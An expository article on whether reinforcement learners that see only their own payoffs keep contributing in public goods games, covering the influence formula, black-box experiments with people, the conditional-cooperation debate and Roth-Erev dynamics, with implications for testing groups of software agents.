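# Whether reinforcement learners that see only their own payoffs keep cooperating in public goods games, and what this means for groups of AI agents

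## The public goods game and learners that see only their own payoffs

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of an endowment to keep and how much to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed factor, and all the players then share it equally, however much each contributed. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, but each player earns most by free-riding, which means contributing nothing while sharing in what the others contribute. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) lists paying taxes, keeping one's distance in a pandemic and cutting one's carbon footprint among the real situations with this structure.

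Textbook treatments of the game assume that players know its rules, but many real participants do not. Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, gives the example of commuters. Their choices of route determine how congested the roads are, but no commuter knows the others' routes or how those routes affect the length of the drive. Software agents that share a server or a database can be in the same position, each with only a log of what it did and how well things went. A reinforcement learner uses such a log to repeat actions that brought high payoffs and drop actions that brought low ones, regardless of how others fare.

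Free-riding earns a player more than contributing, and some learners that see only their own payoffs quickly end up doing it. Others keep contributing for a very long time. Which happens depends on the learning rule, the size of the group and the share of a contribution that comes back to the player who made it.

### The payoff formula

In the simplest version each of n players has an endowment of one unit. Write c for a player's own contribution, anywhere from 0 to 1 (many models allow only the two extremes). The player's payoff is

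u = (1 − c) + R × (sum of all contributions)

The first term is what the player keeps. R is the marginal per capita return, which is the amount each player (including the contributor) receives for every unit contributed. *Directional learning and the provisioning of public goods* (Nax and Perc, 2015) uses this form of the formula.

To see what a contribution does for the player who makes it, suppose the other players together contribute S. The formula then rearranges to

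u = 1 + R × S − (1 − R) × c

The player cannot control the first two terms. The third is the net loss from contributing, which is 1 − R per unit because each unit put in returns R. This term does not include S, so the loss is the same however much the others contribute. When R is below 1, contributing nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a player whatever the others choose.

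Each contributed unit takes one unit from its contributor and gives R to each of the n players, so it changes the group's total payoff by nR − 1, which is a gain whenever R is greater than 1/n. When R is between 1/n and 1, contributing raises the group's total payoff but lowers the contributor's own, which makes the game a social dilemma. In this range, the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only their own action, is for nobody to contribute. That outcome also has the lowest total payoff possible in the game.

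The conflict between individual and group interest disappears when R is outside the range from 1/n to 1. If R is below 1/n, contributing lowers the group's total payoff as well as the contributor's own. If R is above 1, contributing everything is the dominant strategy, so selfish and generous players should behave alike. Experimenters find games with R above 1 useful as a control, because holding back in them helps neither the player nor the group.

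Most researchers report the factor by which the pool grows instead of R, and they use different letters for it. Nax and Perc write r, Burton-Chellew and West write M, and Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in a black box*, write e. Dividing any of these by the number of players gives R. *Learning in a black box* had groups of four people play with e = 1.6 and e = 6.4, which give R = 0.4, a social dilemma, and R = 1.6, which is not one. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, use two players with two dollars each and a growth factor g between 1 and 2, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who invests both dollars adds 2g to the pool, and each player gets g of it. Halving all payoffs, so that the endowment is one unit, gives R = g/2, so their games cover the whole dilemma range for a pair, from 0.5 to 1.

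The growth factor alone is a poor guide to incentives because a player's return on each contributed unit, R, also depends on group size. With a factor of 1.6, R is 0.8 in a pair, 0.4 in a group of four and 0.16 in a group of ten, so a player loses 0.2 per contributed unit in a pair and 0.84 in a group of ten.

### Ten agents and a data store

For example, ten software agents might share a data store. In each round, every agent can spend one unit of effort either on upkeep of the store (c = 1) or on its own work (c = 0). Each unit of upkeep returns R to every agent, where R is 0.3 in one version and 0.9 in the other. Both values are within the dilemma range, which runs from 0.1 to 1 for ten agents.

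| Who contributes | Whose payoff | R = 0.3 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Each agent | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| None | Each agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One | The contributor | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| One | Each of the other nine | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Nine | The free-rider | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Nine | Each contributor | 2.7 | 8.1 |

In the low-return version, an agent that stops contributing while the other nine continue raises its own payoff by 0.7, or almost a quarter. In the high-return version, it gains only 0.1, or about one percent, and the other nine lose a total of 8.1. Standard theory predicts that nobody contributes in either version, because an agent always gains by stopping. But there is no reason to assume that an agent learning by trial and error would find this gain equally easily in both.

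### What a learner can see

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoff functions. They may depend on what the others do and on the player's own payoff function. The restriction is a natural one, since other people's behaviour is usually easier to observe than their reasons for it. (As the title indicates, no rule of this kind can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game, though games with dominant strategies are not where the trouble lies.)

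A completely uncoupled rule needs much less information. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) defines it as one that uses only the player's own past actions and the payoffs that followed them. Young calls such rules "payoff-based" or "radically uncoupled". The player must still know which actions are available, as *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Babichenko, 2012) makes explicit.

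| Information | Uncoupled rule | Completely uncoupled rule |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own available actions | Yes | Yes |
| The player's own past actions and payoffs | Yes | Yes |
| The player's own payoff function, including R | Yes | No |
| Other players' past actions | Yes | No |
| How many other players there are, or whether there are any | Yes | No |
| Other players' payoffs | No | No |

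Fictitious play is a well-known uncoupled rule: the player chooses the best reply to the way others have behaved on average so far. Three completely uncoupled rules matter most for public goods games. Roth-Erev reinforcement makes an action more likely in proportion to the total payoff it has earned. Directional learning moves further the same way after a change that raised the payoff, and back after a change that lowered it. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. (Some versions of Q-learning also take in what other players did, and those are no longer completely uncoupled.)

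The table's row on the payoff function makes the largest difference here. An agent that knows the formula and cares only about its own payoff can work out the loss of 1 − R before the first round, and under fictitious play it will never contribute. But not every uncoupled rule is selfish. Copying the group's average contribution from the previous round is also an uncoupled rule, because it uses actions and no one else's payoffs. If agents that know the formula keep contributing, ignorance of the loss cannot be the reason.

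An agent with a completely uncoupled rule cannot do this calculation and must rely on its log. Suppose that in the high-return version it contributes along with five others and receives 5.4. In the next round it stops, and by coincidence so does one of the five. Four contributors remain, and the agent receives 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The log now shows a loss of 0.8 next to the decision to stop, although stopping by itself raised the agent's payoff by 0.1. The agent cannot tell that another agent also stopped, or even that other agents exist. Nax and Perc point out that such a player cannot even tell whether the rate of return is constant, because its payoffs shift whenever the others adjust.

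People can be put in much the same position. Nax and colleagues had 236 participants play under different information treatments. In the black-box treatment, participants put coins into what the instructions described as a mathematical function with a random component. They saw their own inputs and payoffs but were not told whether anyone else's choices mattered. The standard treatment showed participants the rules and, after each round, the contributions in the group. Together these include everything an uncoupled rule may use. An enhanced treatment added the other members' payoffs.

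The black box also rules out social preferences as an explanation for contributions. A player with social preferences cares about other players' payoffs or about fairness, and may, for example, dislike unequal outcomes. Players who do not know that others exist cannot act on such concerns, so if contributions persist in a black box, the cause must be how the players learn.

The exploration rate is the share of rounds in which a learner acts at random to gather information. Banchio and Mantegazza set it at 0.1 in their simulations. With two actions, a random choice lands on the action the agent rates lower half the time, so an agent at that setting goes against its own estimates in 5 percent of rounds. Ten such agents that all rate free-riding higher would still contribute half a unit per round between them on average, so a contribution level of 5 percent in that group is not evidence that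 the agents have learned to cooperate.

A learner's aspiration level is the lowest payoff it treats as satisfactory. In Young's trial-and-error rule, a benchmark payoff serves as the aspiration level. An agent whose payoffs keep up with the benchmark mostly stays with its current action, while one whose payoff falls below the benchmark and stays there starts trying actions at random. For an agent with an aspiration level of 5, the 5.4 it earned by contributing alongside five others would be satisfactory, even though free-riding in that round would have earned it 5.5.

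### Four things that sustained cooperation can mean

"Sustains cooperation" can describe at least four patterns in a group of learners. They have different causes and lead to different expectations about what the group will do next.

Contributions can fall too slowly for a short experiment to show the decline. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2022) let people put up to 20 coins per round into a black box, grouped with computer players that chose at random. In the last round of a 16-round game, the average input was 9.4 coins in groups of three with R = 0.8 and 9.7 coins in groups of twelve with R = 0.4. Both figures are close to half the endowment, about where people usually start, so the short games alone would suggest that the players learned nothing. Other participants played the same games for 40 rounds and finished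 at averages of 6.2 and 5.4 coins. The rate of decline did not differ significantly between the short and long games, so players in the short games were probably learning too, with inputs falling by well under a quarter of a coin per round. A longer run can reveal such a decline, but experiments and trial deployments often can't run that long.

In a steady mixture kept up by noise, the average contribution levels off above zero and does not fall with more rounds, while individual agents keep drifting between contributing and not contributing. Nax and Perc simulated directional learners at R = 0.7, starting from a population in which nobody contributed, and gave each learner a small chance of adjusting at random. With any such chance above zero, the population eventually left free-riding and settled at a level where some members contributed at least part of the time. With less noise, this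 took longer and the final level was only slightly lower. With no noise, contributions stayed at zero. Other agents benefit from the contributions in this pattern, but they depend on randomness that a designer might remove without considering the effect.

Recurring cycles of joint contribution can also produce the same average. In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations at R = 0.9, two Q-learning agents contribute together for a while, switch to free-riding, find that it now earns them little, and soon go back to contributing. The agents keep no record of each other's play, so they cannot retaliate, although the pattern looks like punishment and forgiveness.

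Averages do not distinguish cycles from a steady mixture. If five of the ten agents in the high-return data store contribute in every round, a different five each time, the mean payoff is 5.0. If all ten contribute in half the rounds and none in the other half, payoffs alternate between 9.0 and 1.0, which also averages 5.0. The two cases differ in the number of contributors per round. That number mostly stays between three and seven if the agents act independently and each contributes half the time, but in a cycle it swings from nearly ten to nearly zero.

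Stable full contribution is the most demanding of the four. All agents contribute in almost every round, and the group returns to this after one of them errs or experiments. Within the dilemma range, full contribution is not a Nash equilibrium, so an agent that tries free-riding while the others keep contributing will see its payoff rise, from 3.0 to 3.7 or from 9.0 to 9.1. A rule that adopts whatever raised the payoff will lead the agent away from contributing. Banchio and Mantegazza note that their Q-learners always learn the best reply to a fixed pattern of play, and so cannot settle on a constant pattern that is not an equilibrium. To sustain full contribution, a learning rule needs something that stops agents from acting on the gain, such as an aspiration level that the cooperative payoff already meets. When R is above 1, contributing everything is in each agent's own interest, so stable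 full contribution there should not be credited to the learning rule.

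## Measuring how clearly a learner's own payoff shows the cost of contributing

An agent in the data store that sees only its own log must pick out the gain from free-riding among the payoff changes that nine other agents cause. How hard that is depends on both R and the number of players.

### The influence formula

In 2021 Burton-Chellew and West proposed a simple measure of the difficulty. A player's influence is the share of the player's possible payoff range that the player's own choice controls. With an endowment of one unit, going from no contribution to a full one changes the player's payoff by 1 − R. Each of the other n − 1 players can add up to R, so between them they can change it by R(n − 1). For R below 1, this gives

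influence = (1 − R) / ((1 − R) + R(n − 1))

The denominator is the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the game. A lone contributor gets the worst payoff, R, and a lone free-rider gets the best, 1 + R(n − 1). In the low-return data store, these payoffs are 0.3 and 3.7, so the range is 3.4. The agent's own choice controls 0.7 of that range.

| Game | n | R | Own choice moves payoff by | Others can move it by | Influence |
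|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, low return | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Large group, low return | 12 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 12% |
| Small group, high return | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 11% |
| Data store, low return | 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 21% |
| Data store, high return | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 1.2% |

The first three rows are games that Burton-Chellew and West had people play.

Influence equals one half when R = 1/n, where the social dilemma begins, and falls towards zero as R approaches 1. So in every public goods dilemma, the other players control more of a player's payoff range than the player does. Contributors therefore find it harder to notice the cost of contributing when their contributions are more valuable to the group.

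Adding players lowers influence if R stays the same. If the growth factor stays the same instead, each new player also dilutes the return, and influence rises. With a factor of 1.6, it is 20% in a pair, 33% in a group of four and 37% in a group of ten. The effect of adding agents to a shared resource therefore depends on which case applies. For example, R stays the same if the resource is a data store that serves every reader equally well, while the growth factor stays the same if the agents split a fixed saving between them.

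### How other players' contributions hide the cost

Burton-Chellew and West describe the benefits from groupmates as swamping the cost of one's own contribution. In the data store example, suppose that each of the other nine agents contributes in a random half of the rounds, and that one agent stops contributing. In the low-return version, its payoff still falls if at least three fewer of the others contribute than in the round before, which happens 12% of the time. In the high-return version, one fewer is enough, and its payoff falls 41% of the time. A log with no information about the cost of contributing would be misleading 50% of the time.

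An agent can do better by averaging over many rounds. Say it contributes in a random half of its rounds and compares its average payoff with and without contributing. The true difference is 1 − R. The nine other agents add random variation with a standard deviation of 1.5R per round, so after T rounds the standard error of the difference is about 3R/√T. The difference reaches twice its standard error when

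T = (6R / (1 − R))²

This comes to about 7 rounds at R = 0.3 and about 2,900 rounds at R = 0.9. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the other agents' habits stay the same. If the others are learning too, the agent's payoffs will also vary as their habits change, and averaging over more rounds won't remove that variation.

To check that influence captures how informative payoffs are, Burton-Chellew and West simulated one player who tried eleven contribution levels, from nothing to everything, in a group whose other members contributed at random. They calculated the correlation between the player's contributions and payoffs, and averaged it over 10,000 repetitions for each of 47 combinations of group size and return from published experiments. The correlation was more strongly negative when influence was greater, and influence accounted for about 73% of the variation in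 the correlation between combinations.

Some of the remaining variation has a simple cause. Influence compares extremes, with all the others contributing nothing at one end and everything at the other. Players who choose independently rarely all move together, and their choices partly cancel out. If everyone's contributions vary equally and independently, the correlation over many rounds is

−(1 − R) / √((1 − R)² + R²(n − 1))

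For the three games that people played, the correlation is −0.73 (three players, R = 0.4), −0.41 (twelve players, R = 0.4) and −0.17 (three players, R = 0.8). Influence is almost the same in the last two games, but payoffs are much more informative in the group of twelve. The data store's values are −0.61 and −0.04. The correlation is the better guide when agents act independently, but influence is more accurate when they tend to switch together, because their effects on payoffs no longer cancel out.

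### People in the black box

The formulas describe payoffs, and real learners might use that information better or worse than the formulas suggest. Burton-Chellew and West tested this in 2019 by having 216 people in Oxford unknowingly play with each other through black boxes, for 16 rounds with 20 coins per round. Everyone played three boxes, but the analysis used only the first, so that learning in one box could not affect the results for another.

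In the game with 43% influence, average contributions fell from 46% of the endowment to 15%. In the games with 12% and 11% influence, they ended slightly above 50%. The black box seems to have hidden the other players well. When the experimenters asked participants afterwards what the experiment was about, at most five of the 216 mentioned anything social, while 57% wrote about risk, gambling or investing.

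The 40-round games described earlier show that people were learning slowly, even though contributions were still near 50% after 16 rounds. Their stated beliefs changed as well. In the 2022 experiment, Burton-Chellew and West asked participants whether there was a best number of coins to contribute and, if so, what it was. The correct answer was zero in both difficult games. In the three-player game (R = 0.8), the average answer was 8.9 coins after 16 rounds and 3.5 after 40. In the twelve-player game (R = 0.4), it was 8.0 after 16 rounds and 4.0 after 40. These beliefs were lower than the same people's final contributions, so contributions alone would slightly understate how much they had learned.

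That experiment also addressed a possible flaw in the original design. When real people share a black box, each one's learning changes what the others experience, and the decline in contributions might depend on this interaction. Replacing the other people with computer players that contributed at random did not significantly change the rate of decline in any of the three games, so a single learner in an unchanging environment is evidently enough to produce a decline. In the easiest game, final contributions were somewhat higher with computers (4.7 coins against 3.0), and Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge that a longer game might have shown a real difference.

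The experiment that Nax and colleagues analysed shows more about how people search. Participants joined new random groups each round, played 20 rounds at a time with 40 coins per round, and played with both the low return (R = 0.4) and the high one (R = 1.6). They made half of the 18,880 decisions in black-box games. Nax and colleagues tested five behaviours that various theories of payoff-based learning assume. All five concern how people react when their payoff has just fallen, compared with when it has held steady or risen.

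| Behaviour in the black box | After payoff fell | After payoff held steady or rose |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same contribution | 23% | 33% |
| Average size of a change (coins) | 11.4 | 9.2 |
| Spread of changes (standard deviation, coins) | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Went back to the previous contribution after trying another | 21% | 8% |
| Average next change after raising the contribution | −6.5 | −1.6 |
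| Average next change after lowering the contribution | +5.5 | +2.5 |

The last two rows together test the fifth behaviour, a bias towards continuing in a direction that paid off. All five differences were statistically significant. Even after an increase that paid off, people cut their contributions by 1.6 coins on average. They reversed less after a change that paid off than after one that didn't, which is a weaker tendency than the one built into simple models of directional learning.

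The five behaviours mostly still appeared when participants knew the rules and could see what others contributed. The main exception was that a successful cut in contributions no longer had a significant effect on the next change. Burton-Chellew and West report that low-return contributions fell similarly in the black box and in the standard game with known rules, from 40 to 50% at the start to about 15%. In both games, about 4% of people still contributed everything in the last round.

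In the high-return games, by contrast, contributing everything is best for everyone, but people approached full contribution slowly, especially in the black box, and some learned to contribute fully while others did not. When R is above 1, the player's own choice changes the payoff by R − 1, which replaces 1 − R in the influence formula. Influence was only 11% in these games, compared with 33% in the low-return ones, which may explain the slow and uneven learning. Nax and colleagues also point to earlier findings that variable payoffs slow people's learning. But slow learning cannot fully explain the behavior of participants who had been told the rules, and Nax and colleagues leave open whether those participants misunderstood the game or cared about earning more than others.

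### A comparison of 237 games

Most public goods experiments explain the rules, so participants could in principle work out the cost of contributing before they start. Contributions still decline, and the leading explanation is conditional cooperation, in which people are willing to contribute if others do, but lower their contributions over time because they match others imperfectly or resent those who give less. This decline can happen without anyone learning about payoffs. For example, if every member contributes 90% of the previous round's average, a group that starts at 50% will fall to 22% by the ninth round.

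In this example, the rate of decline doesn't depend on R or n. But if people learn from payoffs, contributions should fall faster where influence is greater. Burton-Chellew and West used this difference to compare the two explanations across 237 published games from 129 studies. The games had 17,940 participants in total, in groups of 2 to 100, with returns from 0.02 to 0.8. Contributions started at an average of 49% and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster in smaller groups and where the return was lower. Influence predicted the rate of decline better than group size and return as separate variables, and the simulated correlations predicted it better still.

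The participants may still have cared about each other, since people who care about the group might keep contributing longer when their contributions do more good. The total benefit to others, R(n − 1), also appears in the influence formula, so this explanation also predicts a slower decline in larger groups and at higher returns. Burton-Chellew and West tested several versions of it, along with various forms of dislike for unequal outcomes, and none fitted the data nearly as well as learning did. They also searched every combination of group size, return and round for the best-fitting alternative, and found a model in which both group size and return affect the rate of decline, as the learning hypothesis predicts. These comparisons depend on how closely different curves fit group averages from many laboratories. The black-box results are stronger evidence because they show the same pattern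 where concern for others is impossible.

In 27 of the games, players saw each groupmate's contribution and payoff. Within a round, the two have a perfect negative correlation, because whoever contributes less earns more. Influence had no significant effect on the decline in those games, although 27 games are too few to rule one out. Across the whole collection, contributions generally fell faster or sooner when players could see each other's payoffs. If players had already understood the game, they would have learned nothing new from this information. For software agents, this implies that a shared scoreboard could reveal a cost of contributing that isn't clear from the agents' own logs.

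Burton-Chellew and West also looked at ten games, with 255 participants, in which R was above 1. Participants contributed 66% on average at first, although contributing everything would have paid best. Their contributions moved further toward the full amount in games where they had more influence. Influence never exceeded 11.1%, which fits the generally small changes. Spite could explain why people hold back at first, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would contribute more when it is easier to see how contributing affects their own payoffs.

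### The case for conditional cooperation

The main evidence that people respond to each other comes from the strategy method, which Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced to this game in 2001. Participants state in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. Because they respond to stated levels, wrong guesses about the others cannot distort their answers. A later meta-analysis, summarised in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026), classed 61.3% of participants as conditional cooperators and 19.2% as free-riders. In 2010 Fischbacher and Gächter used preferences measured this way, together with people's changing beliefs about their groupmates, to explain why contributions decline. Studies in this tradition put the share of confused participants at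 4 to 10%, while some early experiments had put it at about half.

A second piece of evidence is the restart effect, which James Andreoni reported in 1988. Contributions that have fallen jump back up when the experimenter unexpectedly announces that the game will start again. The announcement should not make people forget that contributing loses money if they have already learned it, but it might well lead those who stopped out of disappointment with the others to give them another chance.

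In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber compared play with limited information to the standard game. They found that simple learning could not generate the kind of dynamics that others attribute to conditional cooperators, and concluded that cooperation and its decay are not purely a product of confusion and learning. This conflicts with the close match found in Oxford between black-box and standard games, and is a reason not to assume that the match holds generally.

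Restarts can also revive cooperation outside the laboratory. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 borrowing groups in Sierra Leone for up to five years. All members lose access to future credit if their group fails to repay in full, so each is tempted to pay less and let the others make up the difference. Repayment rates fell during a loan and rose by about 4 percentage points on average when the next one began, though the groups and their incentives had hardly changed. After each restart, the rates fell faster than before. Sabin and colleagues argue that neither learning nor strategy explains the pattern. In interviews, borrowers described becoming "relaxed" and "tired of paying".

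This is a serious problem for the view that learning explains every decline in human cooperation. It is weaker evidence about the linear game, because in the loan groups a member's payment can decide whether everyone keeps their credit. Paying is therefore sometimes in the member's own interest, and there is no fixed loss per contribution to discover. The lender's staff also reminded groups of their responsibilities before each new loan, which may explain much of the result. Fading effort is also different from conditional cooperation.

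### How the learning side replies

One reply is to have people play against computers. Contributing then helps no one else in the group, so a person who knows this and still contributes has probably misunderstood the payoffs. In *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* (2002), Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban used this method to estimate that confusion accounts for about half of all cooperation in the standard game, and that falling confusion can explain all of the decline in cooperation. They noted that a participant might also contribute to save the experimenter money. The behavioural types found with the strategy method also appear when people knowingly play with computers, which makes it doubtful that the types reflect concern for others.

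In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two explanations by varying only the feedback. They explained the rules to 616 participants in Lausanne and put them in fixed groups of four for nine rounds, with R = 0.4. After each round, some groups saw only their own payoffs, some only others' contributions, some both and some neither.

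Contributions fell from 49% to 18% in groups that saw only payoffs, and from 47% to 29% in groups that saw only contributions. They fell significantly faster, by 1.5 percentage points per round, in groups that saw both than in groups that saw only contributions. This result matters most, because anyone who understands the rules can calculate their payoff from the contributions. The decline in groups that saw both did not differ significantly from the decline in groups that saw only payoffs.

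The claim that social information has a negligible effect is less certain. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster in groups that saw only contributions than in groups that saw nothing, but the difference was not significant. Only 21 groups saw nothing, and the confidence interval runs from 2.2 points faster to about half a point slower. Contributions fell by an average of 2.4 points per round across the 237 games, so an effect close to 2.2 points would be substantial.

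Burton-Chellew and Guérin also tested participants' understanding directly. Before the main game, 82% contributed something in a round with computers, at a cost to themselves and with no benefit to anyone in the game. In another such round at the end, those who had seen their payoffs during the main game had improved most. Only 25% knew that the most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what others give. When asked about their motives, 54% said they had tried to make as much money as possible for themselves, while 28% said they had tried to avoid unequal outcomes.

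The restart effect can be explained in a similar way. It disappears when groupmates cannot see each other's contributions, which suggests that some people contribute after a restart to encourage others, for selfish reasons. It still occurs when people know they are playing with computers programmed to copy human decisions, probably because they are confused. Neither finding requires concern for others, but they do show that people do more than learn from payoffs, since a player who contributes to encourage others is thinking about how they will react.

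*Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) responds to an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which participants had to pass a quiz on the incentives before playing. Wang and colleagues found that, by their measure, only 2.5 to 4% of participants then misunderstood the game, and concluded that confusion does not explain cooperation. Their test question told participants how much the others had contributed and asked for the most profitable response. In the second of their two studies, however, 74% had wrongly answered an earlier question about whether the most profitable response depends on what others contribute.

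Someone who understands the game should get both questions right. Strømland and colleagues suggest that people may get only one right because they believe their own choice can still affect what the others do in the same round. Strømland and colleagues also cite an experiment with 2,042 participants in which about 40% gave a wrong answer to a question like Wang and colleagues', even after a quiz.

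Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the usual, shorter instructions, so we cannot tell whether the quiz reduced confusion. They also point out that participants contributed substantial amounts to computers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to social norms carried over from ordinary life. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang, Li and colleagues argue that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That is sensible advice for measuring preferences, but it does not explain the declines in several decades of experiments with ordinary instructions.

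Experimenters have sometimes found that telling participants outright which choices maximise individual and group income has no significant effect on contributions. If confusion were the main reason people contribute, this information should have lowered contributions. The result is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the learning account, unless many participants ignored or did not believe the instructions.

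### Accounts that combine or reinterpret the two

Both sides may be partly right. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* separates the causes of conditional cooperation by varying what people know about the contributions they are responding to. It attributes about two thirds of the behaviour to residual factors such as confusion and anchoring (the tendency to stay near a number just seen), a quarter to dislike of inequality and a tenth to conformity.

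A learner that sees only its own payoffs can also look like a conditional cooperator. The earlier agent with an aspiration level of 5 is satisfied when five others contribute along with it, so it contributes again. If only three others contribute, it earns 3.6 and is likely to try something else. A researcher who plotted its choices against the others' previous contributions would find that it tends to cooperate after they do, although it has never observed them. In 2016, Ezaki and colleagues showed in simulations that this kind of aspiration learning can reproduce the conditional cooperation seen in experiments on people. So a correlation between one player's contributions and the others' earlier ones is weak evidence of a social preference, unless the experimenter has separated payoffs from social information.

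Most learning models assume that players want money and describe how they learn to get it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from behaviour and works out which rewards would make it reasonable. Hausladen and colleagues applied a version of this method to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people, all of whom had seen their group's average contribution after each round. To check that their sample was typical, they followed Cotla and Petrie in using first-round contributions as a rough indicator of social preferences. They then grouped people whose contributions followed similar paths, even if the turning points came in different rounds, and modelled each person as moving between a cooperative and a defecting intention.

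Besides steady cooperators and free-riders, Hausladen and colleagues identified "Switchers", 21.4% of the total, who changed intention in nearly half of all rounds. Switchers responded only weakly to what others did (a correlation of 0.14, against 0.41 for other types). The researchers argue that gradual learning cannot explain such sharp reversals and that Switchers are experimenting with strategies.

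Their own results may have a simpler explanation, which is that people explored at first and settled down as they learned. This would fit the share of switchers, which was smaller in longer games. It was 41% when a game lasted 7 rounds and 34% when it lasted 10, but only 10% at 20 rounds and zero at 30. The different lengths come from different experiments, though, so other causes are possible. Sharp reversals also occur in the black box, where the average change after a fall in payoff was 11.4 coins out of 40. The types are not clear-cut either, since 26.9% of people in the 10-round games were closer to another group than to their own. Without a black-box comparison, researchers cannot use the model to distinguish a change in people's intentions from a change in their beliefs about what pays.

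The human evidence indicates that learning from payoffs can by itself produce the familiar decline in contributions, and that it is part of the cause even when people know the rules. But it doesn't fully replace social motives as an explanation, and past payoffs alone don't explain the restart results.

### The black box as a control for any agent

The method is the most useful part of this debate for anyone evaluating a group of software agents. A black-box test can show how any agent behaves when it has only payoffs to go on. The tester gives the agent the same choices and payoff formula as in the real task, but removes all mention of other agents, sharing or a common good. The tester then runs the task again with its normal description. If the agent contributes much more under the normal description, something in that description is responsible, perhaps because it prompts a concern for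 the group or a habit of cooperating. If the agent behaves the same way in both versions, payoff learning is enough to explain its behavior, though other explanations are possible.

The version with computer players suits tests of software agents particularly well, because simulated partners can behave the same way throughout, whereas in a live group every agent's learning changes the conditions for the rest. The tester can also choose the group size, and so control how clearly an agent's payoff shows the cost of contributing. This matters because a learner looks like a committed cooperator when its payoffs are uninformative. In the high-return data store, an agent that contributes half the time after 16 rounds may be cooperative, or it may need about 2,900 more rounds to detect the cost.

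A test with one simulated partner avoids this problem. Contributing loses money at R = 0.6 and makes money at R = 3, while influence is 40% in both games. An agent that learns from its payoffs should move towards contributing nothing in the first game and everything in the second. An agent that contributes heavily in both is not following its payoffs, and one that stays near half in both either has not learned or is choosing at random. Language models are harder to test because they may recognise the game from its numbers alone, in which case hiding the other players does not remove what the model learned about such games in training.

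## Predicting what Roth-Erev reinforcement learners will do

Roth-Erev reinforcement is simple enough that a short calculation shows how a group's contributions should change over time. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, based the rule on two old findings about human and animal learning. Choices that led to good outcomes become more likely (the law of effect), and learning starts fast and then slows (the power law of practice).

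### The rule, step by step

The learner keeps one number for each action, called its strength or propensity. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner picks an action at random, with probability equal to that action's share of the total strength.
2. It receives a payoff and adds it to the strength of the action it picked.
3. It leaves the other strengths as they were.

The ratio of the starting strengths sets the probabilities for the first choice, and their sum affects how fast the learner changes. Roth and Erev mostly used a starting total of 10, about the size of the payoffs in their games. A total of 100 slowed early learning and seemed to change nothing else.

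Take one agent in the high-return data store (R = 0.9) that starts with a strength of 5 for each action.

| Round | Agent's choice | Others contributing | Payoff | Strength of contributing | Strength of free-riding | Chance of contributing next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 1 | Contributes | 5 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 5.0 | 68% |
| 2 | Contributes | 3 | 3.6 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 74% |
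| 3 | Free-rides | 4 | 4.6 | 14.0 | 9.6 | 59% |

With the same choices at R = 0.3, the agent would finish at 53%. Free-riding was the better choice in every round, yet in both versions the agent ends up more likely to contribute than at the start. All payoffs in the data store are positive, so the agent becomes more inclined to repeat whatever it does. Free-riding gains on contributing only because each try strengthens it slightly more.

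### The expected motion

Let p be the probability that the agent contributes, Q its total strength, and A the payoff it can expect from contributing. Free-riding then pays A + 1 − R on average. With probability p the agent contributes, which raises p by about (1 − p)A/Q. With probability 1 − p it free-rides, which lowers p by about p(A + 1 − R)/Q. When we weight the two changes by their probabilities and add them, A cancels out:

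expected change in p per round ≈ −p(1 − p)(1 − R) / Q

*Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* (Hopkins and Posch, 2003) gives the version for any game, with an error that shrinks as 1/Q².

The other agents' contributions have dropped out of the numerator, but they are still in Q, which grows every round by whatever the agent earns. If the mean payoff is m, then Q is about m × t after t rounds. The logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) falls by (1 − R)/Q per round, so over time

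odds of contributing ∝ t^(−(1 − R)/m)

When half the agents contribute, m is 2.0 at R = 0.3 and 5.0 at R = 0.9, which gives exponents of 0.35 and 0.02. For the odds to halve, the number of rounds has to grow by a factor of about 7 in the low-return store and about a quadrillion in the high-return one.

In the low-return store, the decline speeds up relative to this formula because m drops towards 1 as agents stop contributing. If all n agents have the same p, we can solve for the expected motion with the changing mean payoff included, and we find that p/(1 − p)^(nR) falls in proportion to Q^(−(1 − R)). With both starting strengths at 5, this gives the following contribution rates.

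| Rounds played | R = 0.3 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 24% | 48% |
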